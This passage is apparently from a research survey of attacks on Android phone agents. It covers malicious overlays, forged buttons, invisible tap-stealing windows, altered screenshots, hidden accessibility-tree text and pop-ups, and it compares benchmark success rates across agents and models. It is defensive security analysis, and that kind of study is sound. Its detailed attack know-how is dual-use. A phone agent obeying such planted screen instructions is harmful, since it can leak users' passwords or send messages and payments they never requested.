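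An accessibility service can also press a button by picking an element from the accessibility tree and asking Android to activate it, without giving a screen position. Such a click does not pass through any window, so a rule about the windows in a touch's path should not affect it. This is consistent with the hidden installation described in *Cloak and Dagger*.

To test their apps, developers can use documented ADB commands to turn off the Android 12 rule for one app or for all apps. Anyone comparing overlay experiments therefore needs to know whether the rule was active.

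### Why the touch rules do not stop a visible instruction

Suppose that an agent is writing to Alice, and a malicious app with the overlay permission displays a strip across the top of the chat containing an instruction to send her something else. The agent captures the screen with the strip in it, and the model reads the instruction and chooses its next action. Android applies the touch rules only when the resulting tap arrives, after the instruction has influenced the model's choice.

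The tap does not have to pass through the strip either, because the strip is at the top of the screen and the send button is at the bottom. Android counts only the windows covering the tapped point, so even a completely opaque strip does not affect the result. The touch rules exist to catch taps that go somewhere the user did not expect, but this tap reaches the button the agent aimed for in the real messaging app. The mistake was in the agent's decision, which Android does not compare with what the user asked for.

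If the strip lay over the button, Android might block the tap. Android would then write a message to the developer log, but an agent that works from screenshots would see only that nothing had happened. The injected instruction would still be on the screen, and the agent could try to carry it out in another way. With a pass-through overlay at 0.8 opacity, Android would not block the tap, so the agent would not be delayed.

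The conclusion applies only to the touch rules. An instruction on the screen does not always succeed, because the model may ignore it. The rules also offer some protection against attacks that send an agent's tap through a disguised window. They help little when the attacker replaces the whole screen before the tap lands, because nothing covers the new screen.

The overlay permission is a more serious obstacle, since an app cannot draw the strip without it. But the user grants it once, usually long before any harmful text appears, and on the basis of the app's stated need for it. A request for the permission is not suspicious in itself, because some apps, such as floating music players, have a good reason to ask. An app also doesn't need the permission to show text in its own screen or in a notification, and an agent may read both. The permission reduces the number of apps that can place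 an instruction over a chat, but Android does not check what an app writes there once it has the permission.

### Controlling what the agent can see

A few of Android's protections affect what is visible. Since Android 12, an app can have Android hide other apps' overlays while its own window is showing. If a banking app does this, an attacker's overlay disappears from the display and therefore from the agent's screenshot. Of all the overlay restrictions, this one comes closest to preventing a prompt injection, and it works without any changes by the agent's maker.

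Overlay hiding works only in apps whose developers have chosen to use it. An agent often passes through the home screen and several apps in one task, and it can pick up an instruction in any of them. If the banking app hides overlays but the shopping app before it does not, the agent may open the banking app with the attacker's instruction already in its record of earlier steps. Cheng (2026), in *VsyncBreaker*, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, also points out that overlay hiding cannot hide another app's ordinary windows. A false login page in the malicious app's own screen therefore remains visible.

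Marking a window as secure can keep an account balance out of the agent's screenshots, but the setting applies to one window at a time. A bank that protects its own window does not remove another app's overlay, so the agent may be unable to see the real payment details but still receive the attacker's text. Android describes the setting as applying to screenshots and insecure displays, while an agent that reads the accessibility tree gets its information another way.

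Since Android 16, developers can mark parts of an app as sensitive (Manuel and Clifford, 2025, *Enhancing Android security*). An accessibility service can't read or operate those parts unless it has declared itself a tool for disabled users. Google Play rejects apps that make this declaration falsely, and Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, blocks them on users' phones. Google recommends the marking for login pages, payment steps and anything that displays personal or financial data. An engineer at the financial company Revolut said the marking would gradually replace protection the company had written itself.

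Android 16 also automatically treats a button as sensitive if the developer has already switched on the old touch filter for it. A setting that began as a defence against tapjacking now also blocks many phone agents. Manuel and Clifford had malware in mind, but the same rule applies to any agent that runs as an accessibility service and is not declared as a tool for disabled users.

For such an agent, the marking can limit the damage from a prompt injection. If a planted instruction tells the agent to confirm a transfer, the agent cannot press the bank's protected button through the accessibility service. It also cannot press the button for a payment the user wants to make, so the user has to complete that step. The marking does not hide the planted instruction, because the attacker has no reason to mark their own text as sensitive, and a misled agent can still act in any app that has not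 adopted the protection. The restriction is specific to accessibility services, and Google does not describe it as applying to agents that use ADB or have system rights from the phone's maker.

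## What a malicious app needs: permissions, installation and escaping detection

How far a malicious app can steer an agent depends partly on what Android lets the app do. Researchers usually describe the attacker as an unprivileged app. They agree that it has no root access (control over the operating system itself) and no system rights from the phone's maker, but they disagree about which permissions it may hold. Two studies of "unprivileged" attackers may therefore be testing quite different apps.

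### Four levels of access

| What the app holds | What it can do by itself | What it can do to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond an ordinary install | Show its own screens, and choose its own name and icon | Pose as another app, show false dialogs in its own window, change the screen before a tap lands |
| Overlay permission | Draw over other apps | Put instructions or forged buttons over another app, catch the agent's taps |
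| Access to shared storage | Read and change files in shared folders | Alter a screenshot before the model receives it |
| Accessibility service | Read and operate other apps' screens | Read what the agent types, show a false login page at the right moment |

The levels are not strictly cumulative. Storage access does not let an app draw over other apps, for example, and an accessibility service can do far more than storage access or the overlay permission allows.

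An app with no permissions can still impersonate another. Wu and colleagues installed apps that copied the names and icons of well-known ones. Mobile-Agent, Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent, which open apps by tapping icons, each opened the copy in all ten trials. The four commercial agents in the study did not, but they often open apps through deep links, which lead to a particular page inside an app and can carry data such as a search term. A malicious app can register the same link pattern as a genuine one and receive the link instead. This worked against all four agents. The researchers could obtain the start and destination of a journey by forging links for a navigation app, and these might be the user's home and workplace.

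Some agents also expose what they type, because they send text to the keyboard app as a broadcast, an Android message that other apps can sign up to receive. Zhang and colleagues asked three agents, Open-AutoGLM, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3, to create a calendar event that included a recipient's name with non-English characters. Their listening app, which needed no permission, intercepted sensitive text from the event in all 20 trials against each agent. The result depends on the text for MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3, which use broadcasts only when the ordinary typing command cannot handle it.

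Even if the agent never opens it, an app with the overlay permission can draw over whichever app the agent is using or bring its own screen to the front.

An app with storage access can insert text into the screenshots that some agents use. Four of the five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested save each screenshot as a file in shared storage, where the app can alter it before a computer collects it. The phone's display does not change, so a user watching it would notice nothing. The attack succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 trials with each of the four agents. The fifth agent, MobA, sends its screenshots straight to the computer and leaves no file to alter.

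An accessibility service reports when another app opens and what anyone types into it, including passwords. Zhang and colleagues used one to detect when WeChat opened and cover it with a copy of its login page. All five agents entered the user's credentials on the fake page in every trial.

### Whether the overlay permission is a privilege

*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of putting hostile content in front of an agent. Overlays score well because they stay on screen long enough for the agent to capture them and can hold as much text as the attacker wants. The paper still excludes them because Android does not grant the overlay permission by default. It tests text that strangers can place in emails, messages and posts, and false dialogs in repackaged apps, which are genuine apps that someone has altered and redistributed. A false dialog needs no permission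 if it appears in the app's own window.

Zhang and colleagues count overlays and shared storage as standard permissions and note that people commonly grant them to utility apps. Wu and colleagues call the overlay permission sensitive but assume a malicious app can get it by asking or deceiving the user.

An app that dims the screen for reading at night becomes privileged under Jin's criterion when the user turns on the overlay switch, but remains an ordinary app under Zhang's. The user did choose to grant the permission, which supports Jin's view, but only to dim the screen. Dimming requires a partly transparent window that covers the display and lets touches through. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of window to show agents text too faint for people to see. The user has no practical way to tell a plain dark layer from one that contains words, so their consent does little to protect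 the agent.

A floating chat bubble is even harder to classify. A legitimate one may display other people's messages over whatever app is open, so a stranger could get an instruction into the agent's screenshot without installing an app on the phone. This would fit Jin's category of hostile text in ordinary messages, although the text reaches the agent through an overlay.

Jin's criterion also leaves out the effort of getting an app installed. A repackaged app needs no permission to show its false dialog, but the user must first install an altered copy of a genuine app. That may be harder to bring about than getting someone to grant the overlay permission to a screen dimmer from an official store. Still, leaving out the overlay permission makes the results conservative, since an attacker who also has it has more options.

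The broader definition can make an attack sound easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that a malicious app can hijack an agent "even without any privilege permissions". But in their list of requirements, the only attack that needs no permission is intercepting typed text, which steals data but does not steer the agent. Their claim about hijacking depends on treating overlay or storage access as ordinary. The overlay permission is a real obstacle for an app with no plausible reason to request it, but most likely to be a weak one otherwise.

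### How criminals get apps installed and approved

Recent banking malware shows that many people can be persuaded to grant much more than the overlay permission. In November 2026, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau described a trojan that spread through fake short-drama apps. According to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), people downloaded the apps from websites and links outside the official stores. The app showed a false Google Play update and asked to set up a VPN connection, which police said was meant to block the phone's security checks. It then installed a second app with no icon, and tutorial screens kept appearing until the user turned on an accessibility service. After that, the trojan could cover the screen and control the phone remotely.

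Between September and 21 November, the bureau's fraud hotline received more than 100 reports of unexplained transfers from online bank accounts, with losses of over NT$17.42 million. Police found the fake app after examining only some of the victims' phones, so the app may not have caused all the losses.

Other campaigns follow a similar pattern. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, traced one from a phishing email to a fake Booking.com update page. The app downloaded there unpacked another that posed as Google Play Services, and the final component abused accessibility features and could draw overlays. *New Android malware uses fake low-battery warnings to steal financial data* (Steele, 2026) describes TZRat, which hides its activity behind a blank screen, a fake update or a fake battery warning. TZRat spreads through third-party stores, download sites and phishing.

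Security researchers often measure such malware by the number of apps it targets. *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures for one trojan from the security company Zimperium, and *Hundreds of Android banking and crypto apps hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) lists 217 targets for another, Rokarolla. These figures measure how many apps the criminals have prepared to attack, not how many people they have robbed. Overlays may also be getting easier to make. According to Group-IB's *RemControl* (2026), AI built the overlays for a trojan aimed at banks in Europe, the Middle East and Canada.

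This evidence supports Wu's assumption about deception only indirectly, because these trojans mostly seek an accessibility service and the reports do not show how often people grant the overlay permission to a malicious app. Someone who can talk a victim through the accessibility warning could probably also obtain the weaker overlay permission.

### Store checks and developer verification

Installing an app from outside a store, known as sideloading, is much riskier. Google says malware is 90 times more common from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for developers. Zhang and colleagues also accept that their attacks pose less risk to people who use only carefully vetted stores.

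Store checks can miss an app that becomes malicious after publication. ThaiCERT's *Android Malware Uses AI to Generate Ad Clicks* (2026) describes apps in Xiaomi's store that were harmless when published and received malicious code through updates. The malware generated fraudulent ad clicks, but an app meant to attack agents could receive malicious code the same way.

Such an app may also be harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues point out that hidden text is dangerous only when an agent reads it. A reviewer who tries the dimming app without an agent would see a working dimmer. Its request for the overlay permission would match its purpose, and it would not need code for stealing passwords or operating other apps. To catch it, the reviewer would also have to examine what the app draws on the screen.

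Google's newest measure, developer verification, requires developers to confirm their identity with Google and register their apps. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the start date in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The requirement began with seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will extend the requirement to every country from January 2027 and, over the following months, to all install sources, including sideloaded apps. Registered apps already make up more than 99 per cent of Android installs.

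People will still be able to install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow" for experienced users, which involves many steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The wait could disrupt scams that rely on urgency, such as a fake update that the victim is told to install immediately. People will also be able to install unregistered apps through ADB, which those who run research agents have often already enabled. Students and hobbyists can also share an app with up to 50 authorised devices without showing government identification.

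Developer verification should make it harder for a known criminal to return under a new name. But it does not show what an app will draw on the screen, and a screen dimmer from a verified developer can still request the overlay permission. The rule also does not yet apply in Taiwan, where the fake drama apps spread.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of a malicious app steering someone's phone agent outside a laboratory. Security Arsenal, a security company, says it knows of no confirmed use of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues developed. The researchers never distributed their test apps.

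Criminals use AI as their own tool for operating infected phones. In February 2026, the security company ESET discovered PromptSpy, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to work out how to stay pinned in the list of recent apps. According to Security Affairs' *PromptSpy abuses Gemini AI to gain persistent access on Android*, the malware sends Gemini a structured description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. This helps it work on phones with different menus. The attack does not involve misleading a phone agent, and the victim does not need to have one.

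The lack of known cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. Agents that can operate a range of everyday apps reached many phones only in 2026, so criminals have had few targets. A successful attack might also look like an ordinary mistake, because the agent would have sent the message or placed the order. The only data so far are laboratory success rates, which don't measure how often an attacker would get a suitable app onto an agent user's phone.

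### What the agent adds on an infected phone

A malicious app with an accessibility service has little need to attack the phone's agent. For example, RatHat, a trojan described in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026), gets the victim to turn on the service, then gives a remote AI model access to the accessibility tree, which the model uses to choose where to tap. The trojan also turns on wireless debugging, reads the pairing code from the screen and connects to the phone through ADB.

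An app with fewer permissions can gain much more from manipulating an agent. Qian and colleagues' app, for example, got agents to send text messages that it had no permission to send itself. Wu and colleagues manipulated AppAgent into resetting a test phone to its factory settings, which an ordinary app isn't allowed to do.

Wu and colleagues also extracted a bank password from an agent's memory. The user had asked Mobile-Agent-v2 to transfer money. When the agent tapped the bank's confirmation button, an invisible overlay caught the tap and opened a page belonging to the malicious app. Planted instructions then led the agent to type the password into the app's form, which gave the app a password it could not have read from the bank's files or the agent's memory. In this demonstration, the user had already entrusted the password to the agent, so the attack would not work against an agent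 that leaves passwords to its user.

The damage can also extend to the computer connected to the phone, where an app inside Android's sandbox normally can't run commands. Zhang and colleagues combined an overlay with an altered screenshot to make AppAgent enter text that the computer then ran as a command. Four of the five agents they tested had the flaw that allowed this, and the attack worked in all 20 trials on each of those four.

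## Pop-ups, forged buttons and instructions drawn over another app

An app with the overlay permission can interfere with an agent in four ways. It can show an instruction or imitate a button, both of which have to mislead the model to work. It can also disrupt the accessibility tree, which causes errors in the software that lists what is on the screen, or place an invisible window over a real button, which intercepts the tap after the model has chosen correctly.

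An instruction, such as the strip of text across the chat with Alice, tells the agent to do something other than its user's task. A forged button can mislead an agent that is still trying to do what its user asked. The malicious app draws a copy of the send button near the real one, and the agent has to choose between them. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find nothing, because the only word on the copy may be "Send".

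The app disturbs the accessibility tree by drawing an overlay that takes the input focus. The overlay adds its own entries at the top of the tree and can mask or displace the messaging app's entries. An agent that looks for the send button by its identifier may then miss it or pick a different element.

An invisible overlay intercepts the agent's tap without affecting the model's decision. The agent sees the ordinary chat and taps the right button, but Android sends the tap to the malicious app's window on top, and the messaging app receives nothing. The malicious app can then open its own screen, where the agent continues unless it notices the change. The bank password demonstration by Wu and colleagues began this way.

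### Why Android 12's touch rule does not stop an invisible overlay

Android 12 blocks certain taps that pass through one app's window to another app. An invisible overlay receives the tap itself, so nothing passes through for Android to block. The older touch filter fails for the same reason.

A tap that the overlay intercepts cannot confirm a payment in the real banking app. The attacker benefits only if the agent then acts on the false screen, for example by typing a password or approving a request.

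Google's December 2025 check, which withholds taps from overlays with an opacity setting below 0.5, may stop some versions of the attack. The check uses only the setting for the window as a whole, and a window can look empty for other reasons, so it probably doesn't catch every invisible overlay. The main experiments with such overlays on agents took place before Google added the check.

### Nine agents against the same attacks

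In May 2025, Wu and colleagues published the broadest comparison of these attacks, using a test system called AgentScan. They tested five research frameworks and four commercial agents, which they identify only as Agent-A to Agent-D. AgentScan installs a malicious app on the phone, gives the agent one of 44 ordinary tasks, such as sending a WeChat message or setting an alarm, and records what happens. All five research frameworks used GPT-4o, so that differences between them would reflect the software around the model.

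The researchers ran ten trials of each attack on each agent. An on-screen instruction succeeded if the agent abandoned its task to do something else. A forged button or transparent overlay succeeded if the agent's tap led to a page the researchers had prepared. Disturbing the tree succeeded if the agent could no longer find a button, tapped the wrong item or gave up. A high score for this attack therefore often means that the agent failed its task, not that the attacker controlled the agent.

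The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

| Agent | On-screen instruction | Forged button | Disturbed tree | Transparent overlay | Pop-up just before the tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DroidBot-GPT | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AppAgent | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Mobile-Agent | 9 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
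| Agent-A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent-B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent-C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent-D, using screenshots | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent-D, using the tree | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

Transparent overlays diverted the taps of seven of the nine agents in every trial. According to the paper's introduction, all nine failed against both transparent overlays and pop-ups, but in its results table, Agent-A resisted both attacks, Agent-B resisted the transparent overlay, and Agent-D resisted the pop-up.

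It is unclear why Agent-A and Agent-B resisted the transparent overlay. Clicks made through the accessibility tree would have avoided it, but all four commercial agents, including the two that failed, use an accessibility service. Agent-A and Agent-B can also inject touches directly, which might not avoid the overlay.

The researchers drew each transparent overlay over the button the agent needed, just before they expected the agent to act. An attacker who didn't know the agent's next step would have to cover more of the screen or guess. Ten trials is also a small sample, so an attack that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 30 per cent.

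### Why screenshot readers and tree readers fail differently

Wu and colleagues displayed their instructions in overlays that appeared in screenshots but did not alter the tree. Mobile-Agent and Mobile-Agent-v2, which work entirely from screenshots, followed the instructions in nine and ten trials respectively. AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT, which get most of their information from the tree, followed them in three and two. When the researchers disturbed the tree instead, AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT failed every time, while the two Mobile-Agent versions were unaffected because they don't use it.

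Agent-D gives the clearest comparison because it is one product with two modes. When it used screenshots, it followed on-screen instructions in eight trials and tapped forged buttons in five. When it used the tree, it did neither, but attacks that disturbed the tree succeeded in nine trials, compared with two in screenshot mode. The transparent overlay succeeded every time in both modes because it appeared in neither the screenshot nor the tree.

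The malicious instruction usually didn't reach the agents using the tree, so their results don't mean they are better at recognising one. An overlay that also put its text in the tree would be a fairer test. Later experiments on MobileRun and Mobile-Use show that agents of this type can follow such text too.

Agent-A, Agent-B and Agent-C resisted instructions for a different reason. According to Wu and colleagues, they rely heavily on fixed workflows, in which a model interprets the user's request and prepared rules carry out the steps. Text on the screen can do little to change these steps. But the rules depend on particular attributes in the tree, and all three agents failed every trial in which an overlay altered those attributes. An agent whose model chooses each step can handle more varied tasks, but it lacks this protection against planted text.

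AppAgent used both the screenshot and the tree and was vulnerable through both. It followed instructions in six trials and failed in nine when the tree was disturbed. A second source of information helps only if the agent compares it with the first and reacts when they disagree.

Forged buttons worked on all five research frameworks, in four to nine out of ten trials each. The real button was still nearby, so an agent choosing at random between two equally convincing buttons would have picked the forgery about half the time. Mobile-Agent-v2 picked it nine times. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents, like people, lack a trusted indicator of what is genuine.

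### Overlays that appear at the critical moment

AgentScan compared agents while keeping the model largely constant, whereas *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) mainly compared models. Its 110 test cases run on an emulated Android phone with 14 apps. In 75 of the cases, an overlay or a deceptive text message appears while the agent is working. In 24, the user's own request is harmful. The other 11 test whether the agent mishandles sensitive material already on the phone, such as a password in a note. A language model drafted the cases, and human experts checked that they were realistic and could run.

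The test software timed the overlays almost ideally for an attacker. When the agent took a preselected action, such as opening a particular app, the software signalled a helper app on the phone, which immediately drew the overlay. An overlay could appear just as the agent was about to enter sensitive data. The helper could also redirect the agent's browser to a copy of a familiar website. A malicious app with only the overlay permission would not receive these signals, so it would have to guess when to draw the overlay or find another way to track the agent's actions.

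After each run, another language model reviewed the agent's actions and screens. It recorded a full success if the agent followed the attack to the end, and a partial success if the agent did some of what the attacker wanted, such as revealing part of the information. It recorded a benign failure if the agent failed at the user's task without being deceived. From these counts, the researchers calculated a vulnerability rate:

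vulnerability rate = (full successes + partial successes) ÷ (all cases − benign failures)

GPT-5 had six full successes, six partial ones and 37 benign failures, so its rate was

(6 + 6) ÷ (110 − 37) = 12 ÷ 73 = 16.4%

The other ten combinations of model and agent software had rates between 40 and 56 per cent. The table lists the seven models tested with Mobile-Agent-v2 and the share of all 110 cases in which the attack at least partly succeeded against each.

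| Model | Full or partial successes | Benign failures | Share of all cases | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 37 | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 20 | 32.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29 | 40 | 26.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5-chat-latest | 35 | 26 | 31.8% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 42 | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 28 | 40.9% | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 32 | 39.1% | 55.1% |

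Leaving out benign failures prevents an agent from looking safe merely because it cannot do the task. It also changes the ranking. Attacks succeeded in 34 cases on Claude Sonnet 4 and 36 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 4 had more than twice as many benign failures, partly because it had trouble locating items on the screen, so its vulnerability rate was ten points higher than Gemini's. The calculation depends on the judging model correctly identifying failures unrelated to the attack.

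These success rates cover all 110 cases, including harmful requests from the user, not just overlays. The researchers broke down the results by type of attack for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Live overlays and messages were the most effective type, so the combined rates probably understate how well these attacks worked on those models. Attacks involving fraud and disinformation succeeded most often.

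The agent software also affected the rate, but not in a consistent direction. Moving from AppAgent to Mobile-Agent-v2 lowered Qwen's rate from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent and raised GPT-4o's from 50.0 to 54.9. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, had a rate of 47.0 per cent. It tended to continue the user's task while also interacting with the deceptive elements, which produced more partial successes. Having the model reflect on its steps lowered the rate in both comparisons, but explicit reasoning did not.

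### Overlays compared with text inside the task

*GhostEI-Bench* does not show whether an instruction is more persuasive in an overlay than elsewhere on the phone. Deivasigamani and colleagues can compare the two because eight of their nine attacks, including both overlays, tried to obtain the phone's build number. They ran MobileRun and Mobile-Use on physical phones.

In the same-app test, the overlay text appeared in the Chrome browser while the agent was doing a task there. In the cross-app test, the researchers used a Chrome overlay to try to redirect an agent working in the messaging app Telegram. In most of the other attacks, they put the instruction in material the user had asked the agent to read. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

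| Location of the instruction | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80 | 25 | 80 | 0 |
| Overlay in the same app | 75 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Overlay from another app | 50 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Hidden entry in the accessibility tree | 95 | 65 | 80 | 40 |
| Web page | 95 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Calendar event | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
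| Note | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Contact's notes field | 85 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Guidance file for the agent | 100 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

The guidance file is a document that MobileRun consults when planning how to use an app. It never appears on the screen. The attack on this file had other goals, such as sending out information the agent had seen. The attack succeeded every time, which suggests that the agent treated such guidance as highly authoritative.

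On MobileRun, overlays generally worked less well than text inside the task's own content. The difference was clearest with Qwen 3.6, where every instruction in app content succeeded in at least 60 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the overlay in the same app and 5 per cent for the overlay from another app. With Gemma 4, the same-app overlay succeeded slightly more often than the calendar event but less often than the other content.

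The 75 per cent for Gemma 4 combines results from four configurations of MobileRun, with and without a separate planning step and with and without screenshots. The same-app overlay succeeded in all 15 trials across three of these configurations and in none of the five trials that combined planning with screenshots. In four of those five, the model still took the planted instruction into its reasoning or plan but did not act on it.

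Similarly, Mobile-Use with Gemma 4 adopted the instruction from both types of overlay in every trial but finished the attacker's task in only 60 per cent. Counting only completed attacks therefore understates how often the agents adopted the instruction. A task with fewer steps than looking up a build number might have succeeded more often.

Screenshots did not reliably protect the agent. Averaged over all the attacks, they reduced MobileRun's success rate with Gemma 4 from 89 to 62 per cent when the agent used a planning step, but increased it from 85 to 90 per cent without one. With Qwen 3.6, they reduced the rate by 7 points with planning and 12 points without.

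Each overlay figure comes from 20 trials for MobileRun and only five for Mobile-Use. The difference between 75 and 50 per cent for the two overlays could be due to chance, but the difference between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on the same-app overlay is much too large for that. Settings pages left open from an earlier trial may also have made some attacks easier. Because these were Chrome overlays, the results may not apply exactly to a window drawn by an unfamiliar app.

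### Why relevance to the task matters

An agent reading a note for its user is likely to treat the contents as things it should deal with. In one test by Deivasigamani and colleagues, the planted instruction presented the build number as another item on a grocery list. An overlay from the browser has no such connection to a Telegram conversation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relevance, because the agent had to read the note to do its job but could have ignored the overlay. A study of desktop computers tested that effect more directly.

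*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) was a forerunner of the phone experiments. The researchers inserted pop-ups into 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, an established test environment for computer software, and 72 from VisualWebArena, an established one for websites. They tested five leading models of the time. On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86 per cent of the steps in which one appeared. The researchers ignored these clicks and drew another pop-up whenever the screen had room for it, so the agent could not get rid of the pop-ups.

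In the standard version, the attacker knew the user's request and put a short summary of it in the pop-up's heading. The researchers then changed only the heading, replacing the summary with a language model's guess at the task based on the screen. The click rate fell from 93.3 to 53.9 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots on the desktop, and from 62.1 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-4o on websites. The agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up in either setting, so they were responding to the text and not just to the box.

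A pop-up can persuade an agent even when it has nothing to do with the task. A fake virus warning got a 90.0 per cent click rate from the screenshot agent, which tended to treat the warning as something to resolve before continuing. On websites, the same warning got only 1.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that agents there also received the warning as text, and that safety training made the models more cautious about it.

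The agents' written reasoning suggests why a relevant pop-up works. At each step, an agent looks for the element that will bring it closer to its goal, and a pop-up that names the goal can look like the next step. Zhang, Yu and Yang examined 50 successful attacks on each of two types of desktop agent. Agents using only screenshots mentioned the pop-up's fake "OK" button in 52 per cent of cases and its summary of the task in 2 per cent. Agents that also received the text of screen elements mentioned the button in 6 per cent and the summary in 62 per cent. Similarly, in AgentScan, a forged appearance had most effect on agents that relied on appearance.

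Pop-ups failed more often when the agent already had a clearer way to complete its task. If the answer to the user's question was elsewhere on the page, for instance, the agent usually reported it instead of clicking. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement lowered the desktop screenshot agent's click rate, but only to 66.5 per cent. Telling agents in advance to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference, perhaps because the agents could not tell which parts of the screen were pop-ups.

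A low click rate at each step can still put a long task at risk. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of clicking at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it clicks at least once in five steps is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

In one test by Zhang, Yu and Yang, with a warning repeated at every step, the agent clicked a reworded pop-up in 10.4 per cent of steps but at least once in 44 per cent of tasks. A persistent overlay on a phone would also give the agent repeated chances to click.

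How closely an overlay can match the user's task depends on the information available to the malicious app. The overlay permission does not reveal what the user asked the agent to do. Even without an accessibility service or an agent that broadcasts its typing, the attacker could prepare overlays for common tasks or for the design of one popular app. An attacker can also run the target agent on a task and study its steps before building the attack, as Jin and colleagues did in *MobileProbe* (2026), although they fully controlled their test environment.

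Automation could make this preparation easier. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test in which one model examines the last three screenshots and another writes a pop-up to match. This requires access to the agent's recent screens, which the overlay permission alone does not provide. The test also corrects a weakness in earlier studies, whose pop-ups often could not be dismissed. The agent can close the pop-up with either of two buttons, and the attack succeeds only if it clicks the one that accepts the false message.

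### What the older rates say about newer models

Most of these overlay results come from older models. The research frameworks in AgentScan ran on GPT-4o, and the strongest models in *GhostEI-Bench* date from 2025. No published test of overlay attacks appears to cover the leading models of late 2026, but more recent research on related problems gives some indication of what has changed.

Newer models still fail more tasks when something unexpected appears on screen. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, interrupted Android tasks with unexpected windows, system alerts and jumps to other apps. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 74.2 to 64.8 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 72.9 to 61.9, and GPT-5.4's from 65.3 to 55.1. The tasks were still possible, and people completed 94.1 per cent of them with or without the interruptions. The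 experiment measured disruption, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could have taken control.

Malicious text inside apps also remained effective against newer models. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in emails, posts, files and the output of external tools. They tested six agents on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. Excluding runs in which the agent never reached the planted text, attacks succeeded between 40.4 and 66.9 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. As in *GhostEI-Bench*, more capable agents were not necessarily safer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, and the lowest was for MAI-UI-8B, a small specialised model that never reached the text in 53 of the tasks.

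An old attack can fail on a new model even though the underlying weakness remains. *SIR* (2026) tested computer-operating agents against a fixed, hand-written injection and a system that improves its own attacks. The fixed injection succeeded in 16 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 per cent with Opus 4.8 and none with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the self-improving system reached 54, 24 and 28 per cent respectively. The fixed injection relied on urgent commands that newer safety measures detect immediately. An alarming pop-up from 2024 would therefore probably succeed much less often today, but an overlay adapted to a particular model could still work.

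Attack success rates also vary with the definition of success, even for a single model. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent based on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B tried to follow web pop-ups in 98.8 per cent of 171 runs and completed what the attacker wanted in 35.1 per cent. Zhang, Yu and Yang count any click on a pop-up as a success, *GhostEI-Bench* counts partial compliance, and Deivasigamani and colleagues count only finished attacks. The rates from these studies therefore cannot be combined into a single trend from older models to newer ones.

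Better models should help least against the transparent overlay, because it shows them no false text to reject or forged button to recognise. The model can choose the right action and still have its tap diverted. A better model may notice afterwards that it has reached the wrong screen, but the malicious app already has the tap. Whether the app gets anything more depends on the agent's next step.

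## Screen content that the agent reads and the user cannot see

A user watching an agent can stop it when a suspicious pop-up appears, but only if the user can see what the agent reads. The user looks at the display, while the agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. The perception gap is the difference between what the user notices on the display and what the agent finds in this data. An attacker can use this gap in several ways to give the agent an instruction that the user doesn't notice.

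| Where the content is | Why the user misses it | What the malicious app needs |
|---|---|---|
| Very faint text | The contrast is too low to notice | The overlay permission, or its own window |
| Rounded corners and camera cutouts | The screenshot has pixels there, but the display doesn't show them | The overlay permission, or its own window |
| The accessibility tree | Android never draws the text on the screen | An overlay, or its own window |
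| A screen shown only to agents | The app waits until an agent is operating it | Its own window |
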